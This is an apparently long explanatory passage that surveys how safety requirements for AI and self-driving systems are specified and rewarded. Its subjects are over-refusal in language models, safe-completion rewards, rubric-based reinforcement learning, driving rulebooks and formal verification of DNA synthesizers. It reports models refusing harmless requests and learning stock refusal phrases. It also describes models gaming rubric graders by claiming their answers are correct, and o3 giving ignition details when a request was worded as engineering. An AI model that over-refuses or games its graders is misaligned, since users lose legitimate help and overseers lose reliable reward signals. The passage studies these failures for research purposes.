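Kim and Kumar (2026) report in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training still often makes models refuse harmless requests, and that teaching models to reason before they answer only partly reduces this. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the reasoning was usually a "rubber stamp" for a refusal. In the few cases where a model explored a harmful reading of the prompt, its final answer tended to become harmful too.

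Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, the model earns up to 0.3 for considering harmful content in its reasoning and up to 1 for a safe answer. A separate reward for being helpful on harmless prompts keeps it from learning to refuse everything. When they applied the combined reward to the whole text, the reasoning grew more harmful even on harmless prompts, and the answers became less useful. Applying each reward only to the part it scored avoided both problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then refused less than similar open models at a comparable level of safety. The method relies on a moderation classifier to score both parts.

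OpenAI changed what it rewards in safety training. Under its older approach, the model judged each request acceptable or not from the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how brittle this was. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suggestive wording.

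For GPT-5, they instead judged the answer. Each category of risk has a written specification of what an answer may contain. In the first stage of training, a model reads this text and reasons about it before answering. The developers then remove the text from the prompt and train on the reasoning and the answer, so the new model has to learn the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1 against the policy, another scores its helpfulness $h$, and the reward is

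$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Multiplying the scores closes the gap left by adding them, since an answer with $s = 0$ gets no reward however helpful it is. It also favors informative refusals over bare ones. With $s = 1$, a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ gets 0.1, while one that explains the general principles and points to the relevant safety standards might get 0.7. However, the product can still reward small violations. If a little forbidden detail raised $h$ to 0.9 and lowered $s$ only to 0.8, the reward would rise to 0.72. Whether this happens depends largely on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

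Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and the other with the new method, and had three to five outside reviewers compare their answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own idea of safety, so this is a held-out measure, unlike Mu and colleagues' evaluation. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusing model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

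But the reviewers were generalists who could easily have missed a dangerous detail in a technical answer. For prompts about biological risks, Yuan and colleagues relied on a model's ratings of severity. That model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's policy-breaking answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, so the new reward can't explain the whole difference.

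### Policies that a model reads, and broader principles

OpenAI has also built graders that take the policy as input. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from October 2025, a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text complies. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding agreement with correct judgments from human experts, so human judgments shaped the grader even though nobody labels the outputs it now checks. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy.

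Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write example conversations and rank possible responses, so a model does work that human raters once did. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically.

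Mu and colleagues had argued the reverse. They said that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which an early version of Anthropic's method used, leaves the model too free to decide what counts as harmful, and that a deployed product needs a more detailed policy. Both positions have a point. A rule about hotline numbers is easy to check but fails in a case its writers didn't foresee. A principle about caring for the user covers that case, though an outsider can't easily tell whether the model ranked the responses well. No experiment described here trained the same model both ways.

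### Rubrics as rewards

Mu and colleagues used one set of rules for each response type, but many developers now write a separate list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, for every prompt. A language model checks the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics draw on human experts or high-quality substitutes, give facts more weight than style, and include negative criteria for common or dangerous errors.

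Rubrics often lack the negative criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the medical experiment mentioned earlier. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts, while judges without it mostly preferred the model from before training. In the rubrics the paper examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the facts being right or on leaving something out. Training made the model's answers more complete, but on a seven-point scale they lost 0.85 points for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

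Written rules suit hard refusals better than long replies. Twelve of the 15 propositions that Mu and colleagues used for hard refusals describe something the reply should not contain. A good refusal is short and much the same every time, so people can list most of what might go wrong with it, which they can't do for a page of medical advice.

Weak graders also add errors. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the medical criteria during training, then examined the criteria it judged the model to have newly met. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these successes early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Splitting a policy into single propositions, as Mu and colleagues did, should make this mistake rarer.

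Models also learn to persuade the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers in one training run began to include claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. When a language model rescored those answers with instructions not to reward such claims, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety criteria, in which models learn stock refusal phrases to satisfy a criterion and become less helpful.

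*Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list of criteria. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't penalize faults that no criterion covers.

When the model is an agent that acts through software tools, exact checks can replace part of the grader's judgment. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents on safety rubrics, includes a simpler rule-based reward for comparison. On a harmful request, the agent gets no reward if it calls any tool. On a sensitive request, every tool it calls must be on a list of safe tools. Software can check both conditions from the record of calls, without a language model that the agent could persuade. Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful and which tools belong on the list, and someone or something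 still has to read the text to judge whether it amounts to a refusal.

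## Conflicting driving rules and human comparisons

Rules about distances and lane markings can be exact, unlike OpenAI's refusal rules, but they can still conflict. Suppose a cyclist swerves around a pothole just ahead of a car. The car is too close to stop, and a solid line separates its lane from the oncoming one. The car can stay in its lane and pass dangerously close, or cross the line and leave enough room.

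A verifier can correctly report that each trajectory breaks one rule, but this doesn't show which breach is worse. Ranking the trajectories by the number of rules they meet produces a tie, and so no preference pair. Such conflicts happen on real roads. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. It also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid taking its passengers through a large puddle. Most people would probably excuse the Waymo but not the Tesla.

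### Rules with scores and priorities

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed the rulebook, a way to write down which breach is worse, and used it for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule $r$ gives a trajectory $x$ a violation score $r(x)$, which is zero if the trajectory fully complies. The score matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If the speed rule gave every speeding car a score of 1, a car already over the limit would gain nothing by slowing down, so they suggest counting the time spent over the limit. For collisions, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

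A rulebook also orders the rules by priority. One rule can rank above another, or the two can have equal rank. The order can also leave them incomparable, which means that nobody has decided which matters more. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

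$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it does better on something more important.

Here are four trajectories for the car behind the cyclist, with invented scores:

| Trajectory | Speed when hitting the cyclist | Shortfall from a 1.5 m gap | Distance over the line |
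|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 15 km/h | 1.5 m | 0 |
| Close pass | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |
| Narrow crossing | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m |
| Wide crossing | 0 | 0 | 1.4 m |

Suppose the collision rule ranks above the other two, and the gap and line rules are incomparable. The narrow crossing is then better than braking in a straight line, because it does worse only on the line rule and does better on the higher-ranked collision rule. It is also better than the wide crossing, which differs only in going further over the line.

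The rules don't yet rank the close pass against the narrow crossing. Neither hits the cyclist, so they tie on the collision rule. The close pass is worse on the gap and the narrow crossing is worse on the line, so someone has to decide which of those rules takes priority. Ranking the gap above the line makes the narrow crossing the best of the four trajectories, and the reverse order makes the close pass the best. Censi and colleagues ran both orders on planning software with a stationary vehicle in the way. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. With lane keeping first, it stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle.

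Many driving benchmarks avoid undecided pairs by adding up weighted scores, which *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes as placing all rules at equal rank. The weights then determine how much of one breach offsets another. If 1 km/h of impact carries the same penalty as 10 cm over the line, then, leaving the gap aside, hitting the cyclist at 5 km/h is penalized less than crossing the line by 60 cm. A strict priority prevents this trade-off, but it can demand too much when outcomes are uncertain, since a car that ranks expected collisions first would cross the line for even a tiny reduction in risk. Both 2026 papers extend rulebooks to cover risk.

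A verifier reward also has to be a number, while a rulebook gives only an order. Chang and colleagues convert the order into a number by assigning a penalty of $2^m$ for breaking a rule that has $m$ rules below it, so breaking one rule always carries a larger penalty than breaking every rule below it. In the example, the penalty is 4 for a collision and 1 for each of the other breaches. Braking in a straight line therefore gets a total penalty of 5, and the other three trajectories get 1 each. The conversion turns the undecided pair into a tie and does not account for how far the car crosses the line. Chang and colleagues use this number to test driving software, not to train it.

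### What a crowd of drivers chose

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two simulated drives through the same traffic scenario was more reasonable. The team, most of whom worked at the self-driving car company Motional, created 92 scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. They showed pairs of videos to 65 annotators recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Annotators had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass a test with easy pairs. They made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

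On 763 pairs (45%), more than 90% of the annotators chose the same video. On 180 pairs, they split 60 to 40 or closer. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices and labeled the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as the better one. The median annotator agreed with these labels 84.1% of the time.

Experts had written 14 rules and a rulebook without seeing the data. On its own, the rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. On the other pairs it matched 78.9% of the labels. The researchers then let a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, settle the undecided pairs. They compared this combination with models that learned from the rules' violation scores but had no fixed priorities:

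| Method | All pairs | Over 90% of annotators agreed | Split 60–40 or closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of scores) | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |

The random forest predicted the annotators' preferences best overall, but one of its errors matters more than its average performance. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, and the rulebook ranks the two outcomes the same way because its top rule protects pedestrians. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. About 14% of the pairs contained a collision, so the training data included collisions.

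Strict priorities failed on another pair of trajectories. One passes much too close to a vehicle on the right, and the other strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second. The rulebook ranks the first higher because the wrong-side rule has priority over the clearance rule, so even a tiny breach of it outweighs a large breach of clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches below a threshold learned from data.

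The comparisons also revealed faults in the rules. In one scenario, a car changed lanes to leave more room for a pedestrian who was not on the road, and none of the 14 annotators preferred this. The gap required by the rules was probably too large. Another comparison showed that the rules did not require the car to yield to someone on a crosswalk.

A rulebook could replace the rule count in the Texas driving experiment. Software would label the pairs that the rulebook's order of rules can decide, and people would label the rest, which make up only 7% of the pairs in Helou and colleagues' data. But people would never see the pairs that the rulebook decides wrongly, such as the one in which all 14 annotators disagreed with it. None of the studies described here has fine-tuned a language model this way.

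The crowd's choices can't settle the cyclist example, because the scenarios contained no bicycles. They also had no traffic lights or stop signs, and other road users did not react to the car. Some videos didn't clearly show whether a collision had occurred, which may explain a few of the odder choices.

### Priorities that change with the situation

Chang and colleagues tested a newer rulebook on the same comparisons. They arranged 19 rules in seven groups and ordered the groups, because 19 separate rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders. The default order matched 80.9% of the labels, or 81.8% after they tuned thresholds such as the minimum gap. Using a separate order for each scenario raised the match to 86.0%. They appear to have chosen each order using the same comparisons they then scored, so the match would probably be lower on new scenarios.

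One scenario shows a limit of ranking the rules in a fixed order. Several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the default order favored a sudden lane change to restore the gap. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. The clearance score does not measure who caused the breach.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation among people, noting that the median annotator matched the crowd's labels 84% of the time. But a rulebook could match those labels more often than one person does. The results imply that Helou and colleagues' rulebook, when helped by the decision tree, made about a quarter of its errors on pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed.

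The wording of a rule can matter as much as its priority. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as on the wrong side only if its center was there, rather than if any part of it was, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. If the solid-line rule also used the center, a car of normal width could cross the line by 60 cm without breaking the rule, and the rule would no longer conflict with the cyclist's gap.

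### Learning the goals as well as their order

Both rulebooks started from rules that experts had written. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) instead infer the goals and their order of preference together, from a person's comparisons of pairs of event sequences. An ordinary preference label can record only which sequence is better, but here the person can also say that the two are equally good or that they can't be compared.

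Their main example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. The user most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. Two outcomes fall in between, and the user considers them incomparable: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids.

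The method infers an automaton that reads a sequence one event at a time and ends in a state with a rank. The ranks are partially ordered, like the rules in a rulebook. To build the automaton, software first puts sequences that the person called equally good in the same group, including those linked by a chain of such answers. It orders the groups according to the stated preferences, then builds a tree with a branch for every sequence. Finally, it merges tree states wherever this doesn't force sequences from different groups into one state. Merging lets the automaton rank sequences that nobody compared.

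Rahmani and Fu prove that the method recovers the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons cover every transition, distinguish every pair of states and determine the order of the ranks. Deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Even this small garden requires many comparisons. Rahmani and Fu tested the method on random samples of 200 sequences. It recovered the right automaton in nine of ten samples when each sequence was compared with half of the others, but in only six of ten when each was compared with a third. The first setup requires about 10,000 answers, which would take a person 28 hours at ten seconds each. In these tests, software generated the answers from the known preferences. Choosing the most informative pairs should reduce the number of comparisons, but Rahmani and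 Fu leave that to future work.

The method also assumes that every answer follows from one fixed preference. Suppose someone says that crossing the line is better than a close pass, and that a close pass is better than a collision. They then say by mistake that crossing the line and a collision are equally good. This puts the two in the same group, which is now both better and worse than a close pass. No automaton fits these answers, and the method has no step for deciding which one to discard.

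The Bradley-Terry model can fit contradictory answers, since it treats a split of 29 to 5 as a difference in scores. But it gives every trajectory a score, so it can't represent a pair that nobody can rank. A method for groups would need to handle both contradictions and pairs that can't be ranked, because the answers of 65 people won't follow one preference even if nobody makes a mistake.

### Who should set the priorities

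Popular preference is a weak basis for deciding whose safety comes first. Helou and colleagues asked participants which driving looked more reasonable, not which rule should have priority in law. They also required participants to have extensive driving experience, which excluded people who walk or cycle because they don't drive. Those people bear much of the risk when a car passes too closely. Even a majority of a representative sample might accept that risk to cyclists to save drivers time.

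Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make these decisions either. They want national and global regulation, based on informed public debate, to set the priorities for safety and liability. One of their experiments supports this. A car traveling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 meters ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and can't avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault takes priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A company that pays for the crashes it causes has a reason to choose the second ranking, even though it leads to a harder impact.

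Expert panels can study crash statistics, which annotators can't see in a short video, but experts also disagree. Helou and colleagues' rulebook ranks keeping clear of pedestrians on the road above staying on the correct side. Chang and colleagues' default order ranks them the other way around, though they say users should adapt it. Both match about 80% of the crowd's labels, so an average score doesn't show which order is right for a rare conflict.

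*DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of conflicting traffic rules, uses another fixed order, with pedestrian life at the top and road markings above defensive driving. Under this order, the car may cross the line to give the cyclist a 1.5-meter gap only if someone classes that gap as protecting life rather than as defensive driving.

The law resolves some conflicts through exceptions. The UK Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid double white line to overtake a cyclist traveling at 10 mph or less, if necessary and if the road is clear. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to formal traffic rules. A car using it could record that an emergency legally justified breaking a rule, so that others could review the decision. But legislators can't foresee every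 emergency. For example, the overtaking exception doesn't cover a fast cyclist who swerves around a pothole.

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict ranking of two trajectories: adding a priority between incomparable rules, combining rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities, with human safety at the top, and manufacturers could fill in the rest without overturning them. Crowd comparisons could help set thresholds for details such as comfortable gaps.

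Censi and colleagues estimate that it would take about 200 rules to cover driving in Massachusetts or Singapore completely, which makes 19,900 pairs of rules. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups would leave only 66 pairs of groups to debate. The regulator would also have to inspect how software scores each rule. For example, the 25-rule rulebook in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) includes entries for turn signals and lane selection that no trajectory can violate.

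The proof gives no such protection when someone adds a rule higher up. The duty to yield on a crosswalk, which the experts had left out, belongs near the top, where it could reverse earlier rankings. A manufacturer that found the gap could not fix it alone, and the regulator would have to reopen the order of the rules.

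## Harm and other requirements that resist formal specification

A rulebook for driving works because software can measure each breach, for example by how close a car came to a cyclist. Nobody has a comparable measure for "do not harm anyone". A dispute about DNA synthesizers, which build DNA from a sequence of letters, shows that the choice of which requirement to prove matters a great deal.

### Proofs for a DNA synthesizer

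In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss a scenario from a Center for AI Safety report in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They argue that proofs could stop the attack at every stage. AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and a synthesizer would not run without a proof of safety. Secure hardware in the synthesizer would check compliance before each job and delete its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering.

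Both later co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which includes a narrower goal: synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". The paper lists this among the tasks that need no complex specification. If $L$ is a list of forbidden sequences, the narrow requirement is

$$\text{for every } x:\ \text{make}(x) \rightarrow x \notin L,$$

and the broad one is

$$\text{for every } x:\ \text{make}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{harmful}(x).$$

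Software can check the narrow requirement by comparing letters, but whether a sequence is harmful depends on what happens after the DNA leaves the machine, including whose body it enters and what someone does with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs lead to.

Meeting the narrow requirement guarantees the broad one only if the list contains every harmful sequence. An unlisted sequence that differs from a listed one by a single letter may be just as dangerous. The rule could forbid similar sequences too. For a stretch of 200 letters, 601 sequences differ by at most one substituted letter and about 180,000 by at most two, and software can still recognize them all. But a biologist has to decide how much similarity is too much, and a wider margin blocks more harmless sequences.

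The synthesizer could instead make only sequences on an approved list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such rules conservative, meaning they are intended to be sufficient for safety but not necessary for it.

| Rule | How software checks it | Harmful sequences it allows | Harmless sequences it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the forbidden list | Compares letters | Those that nobody listed | Listed by mistake |
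| On the approved list | Compares letters or checks a signature | Those approved by mistake | Those that nobody has reviewed |
| Not harmful | No known method | None, by definition | None, by definition |

To enforce an approved list, biologists could digitally sign each sequence they approve, and Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware could check the signatures. A proof could then establish that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, provided nobody can forge a signature or bypass the hardware. Whether the signed sequences are harmless would still depend on the biologists' review.

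*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also outlines a screening system with a much broader specification. The system must reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that could benefit human health. A viral gene used in a vaccine might meet both descriptions, and the system would then have to both reject and accept the same sequence. Someone has to resolve the conflict by giving one clause priority or narrowing the wording.

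The system would also verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. With a bound of one in a million per order, ten million orders could still include ten harmful ones on average. Calculating the risk requires a model of how sequences cause disease and how people might use them.

### Moving the problem into the world model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is rhetorical, but he has serious reasons for thinking the proof would be hard. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and he thinks a proof would also need quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs, and supports formal verification as one approach among several.

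*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. This objection doesn't affect the narrow requirement, because once the list exists, checking an order against it requires no knowledge of biology.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally to combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. He thinks this only shifts the developer's problem to convincing everyone that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather developers spent that time listing specific threats and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

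*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The paper shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a rule proven to hold in the model holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is only about 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the error rate, which for an unfamiliar virus may be as hard as building the model.

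Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A statement with no proof therefore fails in at least one model of the axioms, but that model may not resemble the real world. For example, axioms that leave out human biology are consistent with water being poisonous, so nobody can prove from them that water is safe. The lack of a proof does not give an adversary a way to poison people with water.

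In their Q&A, Tegmark and Omohundro say that work on provable safety can proceed before anyone formalizes "Don't harm humans", because proving easier properties, such as those in computer security, is already valuable. This is their best defence, and it supports proving narrow properties, but not their claim that biochemical designs could be proven safe for humans.

### Perception, open texture and context

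"Harmful" is hard to formalize for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One is perception. The rule "keep at least 1.5 meters from every person" has an exact meaning when everyone's position is known, but a car learns positions only from its sensors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole vehicle even when they can't specify correct object detection. For example, they can write a formula for the distance between a car and a person, but they have none for which images contain a pedestrian.

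In a simulator, software can check the distance between the car and each person exactly. On the road, it can check only the distance to each person the car has detected. To measure how much this check misses, engineers could give people on a closed track independent position trackers and compare their true distances with the distances the car calculates.

Words such as "reasonable" are hard to formalize even with perfect sensors. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart used the term "open texture" for this uncertainty about borderline cases, which the people who write a rule can't fully settle in advance.

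A formal substitute might forbid any motorized object that weighs more than 50 kilograms. A gate could check this, but it would stop ambulances and many electric wheelchairs while admitting a racing cyclist. An exception for emergencies would introduce another open-textured word. One way to find such faults is to search for cases where two candidate definitions give different verdicts and ask people which verdict they accept. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI systems could help generate these cases. However, this search would miss any fault that both definitions share, such as excluding ambulances.

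Other requirements depend on context or intent. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the example of chemotherapy, which may help a patient whom doctors hope to cure but harm one receiving palliative care. A specification that can refer only to the drug and the dose cannot distinguish between these two patients. Adding the aim of treatment to the patient's record, and a corresponding proposition to the specification, would solve this particular problem.

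Intent is harder to record, so specifications usually use credentials or a stated purpose instead. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to formally specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password satisfies that specification.

A specification is missing context if two cases match in every proposition it can use, but people have good reason to judge them differently. No formula built from those propositions can give the right verdict on both cases. The designer then has to add information or accept an error on one of them, such as refusing both orders when only one is dangerous.

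Formally specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice could require a very detailed world model, because the consequences of advice depend on facts about the user and the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers an alternative rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking compliance would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, and the rule would still permit dangerous advice that the model wrongly believed to be safe.

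### Disputed values, unforeseen hazards and infeasible checks

Sometimes people can write the requirement in two exact ways and disagree about which is right. Young considers a hospital that must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Suppose that without treatment each of the five would suffer 3 units of harm and the severely injured patient 10, and that treatment prevents all of it:

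| Choice | Total harm left | Worst harm to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the five | 10 | 10 |
| Treat the one | 15 | 3 |

Suppose doctors can treat either five patients or one patient who faces more harm than any of the five, but less than the five combined. A rule that minimizes total harm treats the five, and a rule that minimizes the worst individual harm treats the one. Both rules can be formalized and checked by software, but choosing one leaves out the views of everyone who prefers the other. Giving people the same facts and predictions shows whether a dispute is of this kind. If they still disagree, a better medical model won't settle the question, and someone with the authority to decide has to choose, as with priorities among driving rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that collective deliberation should ideally set the criteria for acceptable risk.

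Hazards that nobody foresaw raise a different problem, because no one knows which propositions to include. A list of known human viruses compiled in 2018 could not have included SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A list of approved sequences could have kept a synthesizer from making the virus before anyone had identified it, but would also have blocked harmless new sequences until someone reviewed them.

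*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state. A moving car, for example, can't wait for a review, and disabling its controller would be dangerous. Switching to a backup helps only if the monitor can detect that the world model is wrong.

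Researchers can't test a specification against unknown hazards, but they could approximate such a test by withholding reports of some past accidents from the people writing the specification, then counting how many of those accidents the finished version would have prevented. The result would probably be too favorable, since past accidents have already shaped what engineers know.

A requirement can also be exact but take too much computation to check. For example, "For every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, the model's reply does not contain this password" has a clear meaning but covers an enormous number of prompts. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even models with a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

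Treating a model's rounded numbers as exact real numbers makes the mathematics easier, but it can give wrong answers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0 instead of 1. A proof that uses this simplification can still be useful if its safety margin is larger than the largest possible rounding error, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in calling such conclusions completely irrelevant.

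The formal substitute in this case is a filter that searches each reply for the password before the user sees it. Like any check on single outputs, it covers only the replies it searches, and someone with the model's weights can remove it. The filter would also allow a reply that spells the password backwards, but the original requirement permits that too.

A requirement is unclear, rather than just hard to compute, if someone with unlimited time and computing power still couldn't decide every case from the written text. Faster methods would help with the password rule, which such a person could decide in every case, but not with "reasonable speed", because the text doesn't define which speeds are reasonable.

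### An impossibility theorem for harm

Young argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible even in principle. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result known in advance has zero. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If $O$ is the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless and $S$ is the information in the specification, Young's theorem is

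$$I(O;S) < H(O),$$

where $I(O;S)$ is their mutual information and $H(O)$ is the entropy of harm. In other words, some uncertainty about harm always remains for anyone who knows only the specification.

In the proof sketch, harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. If the two sides were equal, the specification would fully determine what is harmful, contradicting the premise that harm is external.

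The theorem depends on what "external" means. Suppose a regulator keeps a list of forbidden sequences and "harmful" means "on the regulator's list". The list is external to the synthesizer, but a synthesizer with an exact copy has complete information about it, so the two sides are equal. The theorem therefore does not follow if "external" only means "defined elsewhere". If "external" instead means that the specification does not determine what is harmful, the proof assumes its conclusion.

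The conclusion may well be true of harm in the ordinary sense. Young points out that harm depends on context, that it sometimes becomes visible only years later, and that people add new categories, such as emotional harm. These observations are good reasons to expect gaps in any specification, but they don't follow from the theorem.

Young also defines semantic entropy, the uncertainty about what a word means. If half of all people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that when semantic entropy is above zero, no formal system can guarantee agreement with the true classification. To support this, Young infers from $H(O) > 0$ that $I(O;S) < H(O)$, which doesn't follow. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a clear photograph of the result captures that whole bit,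 so $I(O;S) = H(O)$.

Young calls the framework falsifiable and proposes testing the weaker inequality $I(O;S) \le H(O)$. That inequality holds for any two quantities, so no measurement could refute it. In Young's example, harm has an entropy of 0.8 bits across 1,000 medical cases and a system captures 0.4 bits. This result would show that one system is incomplete, but it wouldn't show that every system must be.

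Young's suggestion to measure the entropy of harm through human disagreement is mistaken, because the two can differ. If everyone agreed on every case and half the cases were harmful, disagreement would be zero but the entropy would be one bit.

Young proposes the ratio $I(O;S)/H(O)$ as a measure of safety and says that a system with a lower ratio is more dangerous. Consider 100 orders for DNA, ten of them harmful, and three screening rules:

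| Rule | Harmful orders filled | Harmless orders refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short forbidden list | 4 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.49 |
| Conservative rule | 0 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 0.31 |
| Exactly the wrong verdict every time | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 1.00 |

The worst rule gets a perfect ratio, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can work out the right answer from its verdicts. The conservative rule has the lowest ratio, although it is the only one that fills no harmful orders. It refuses harmless orders as well as harmful ones, so its refusals reveal less about which orders are harmful, but preventing harm doesn't require telling them apart.

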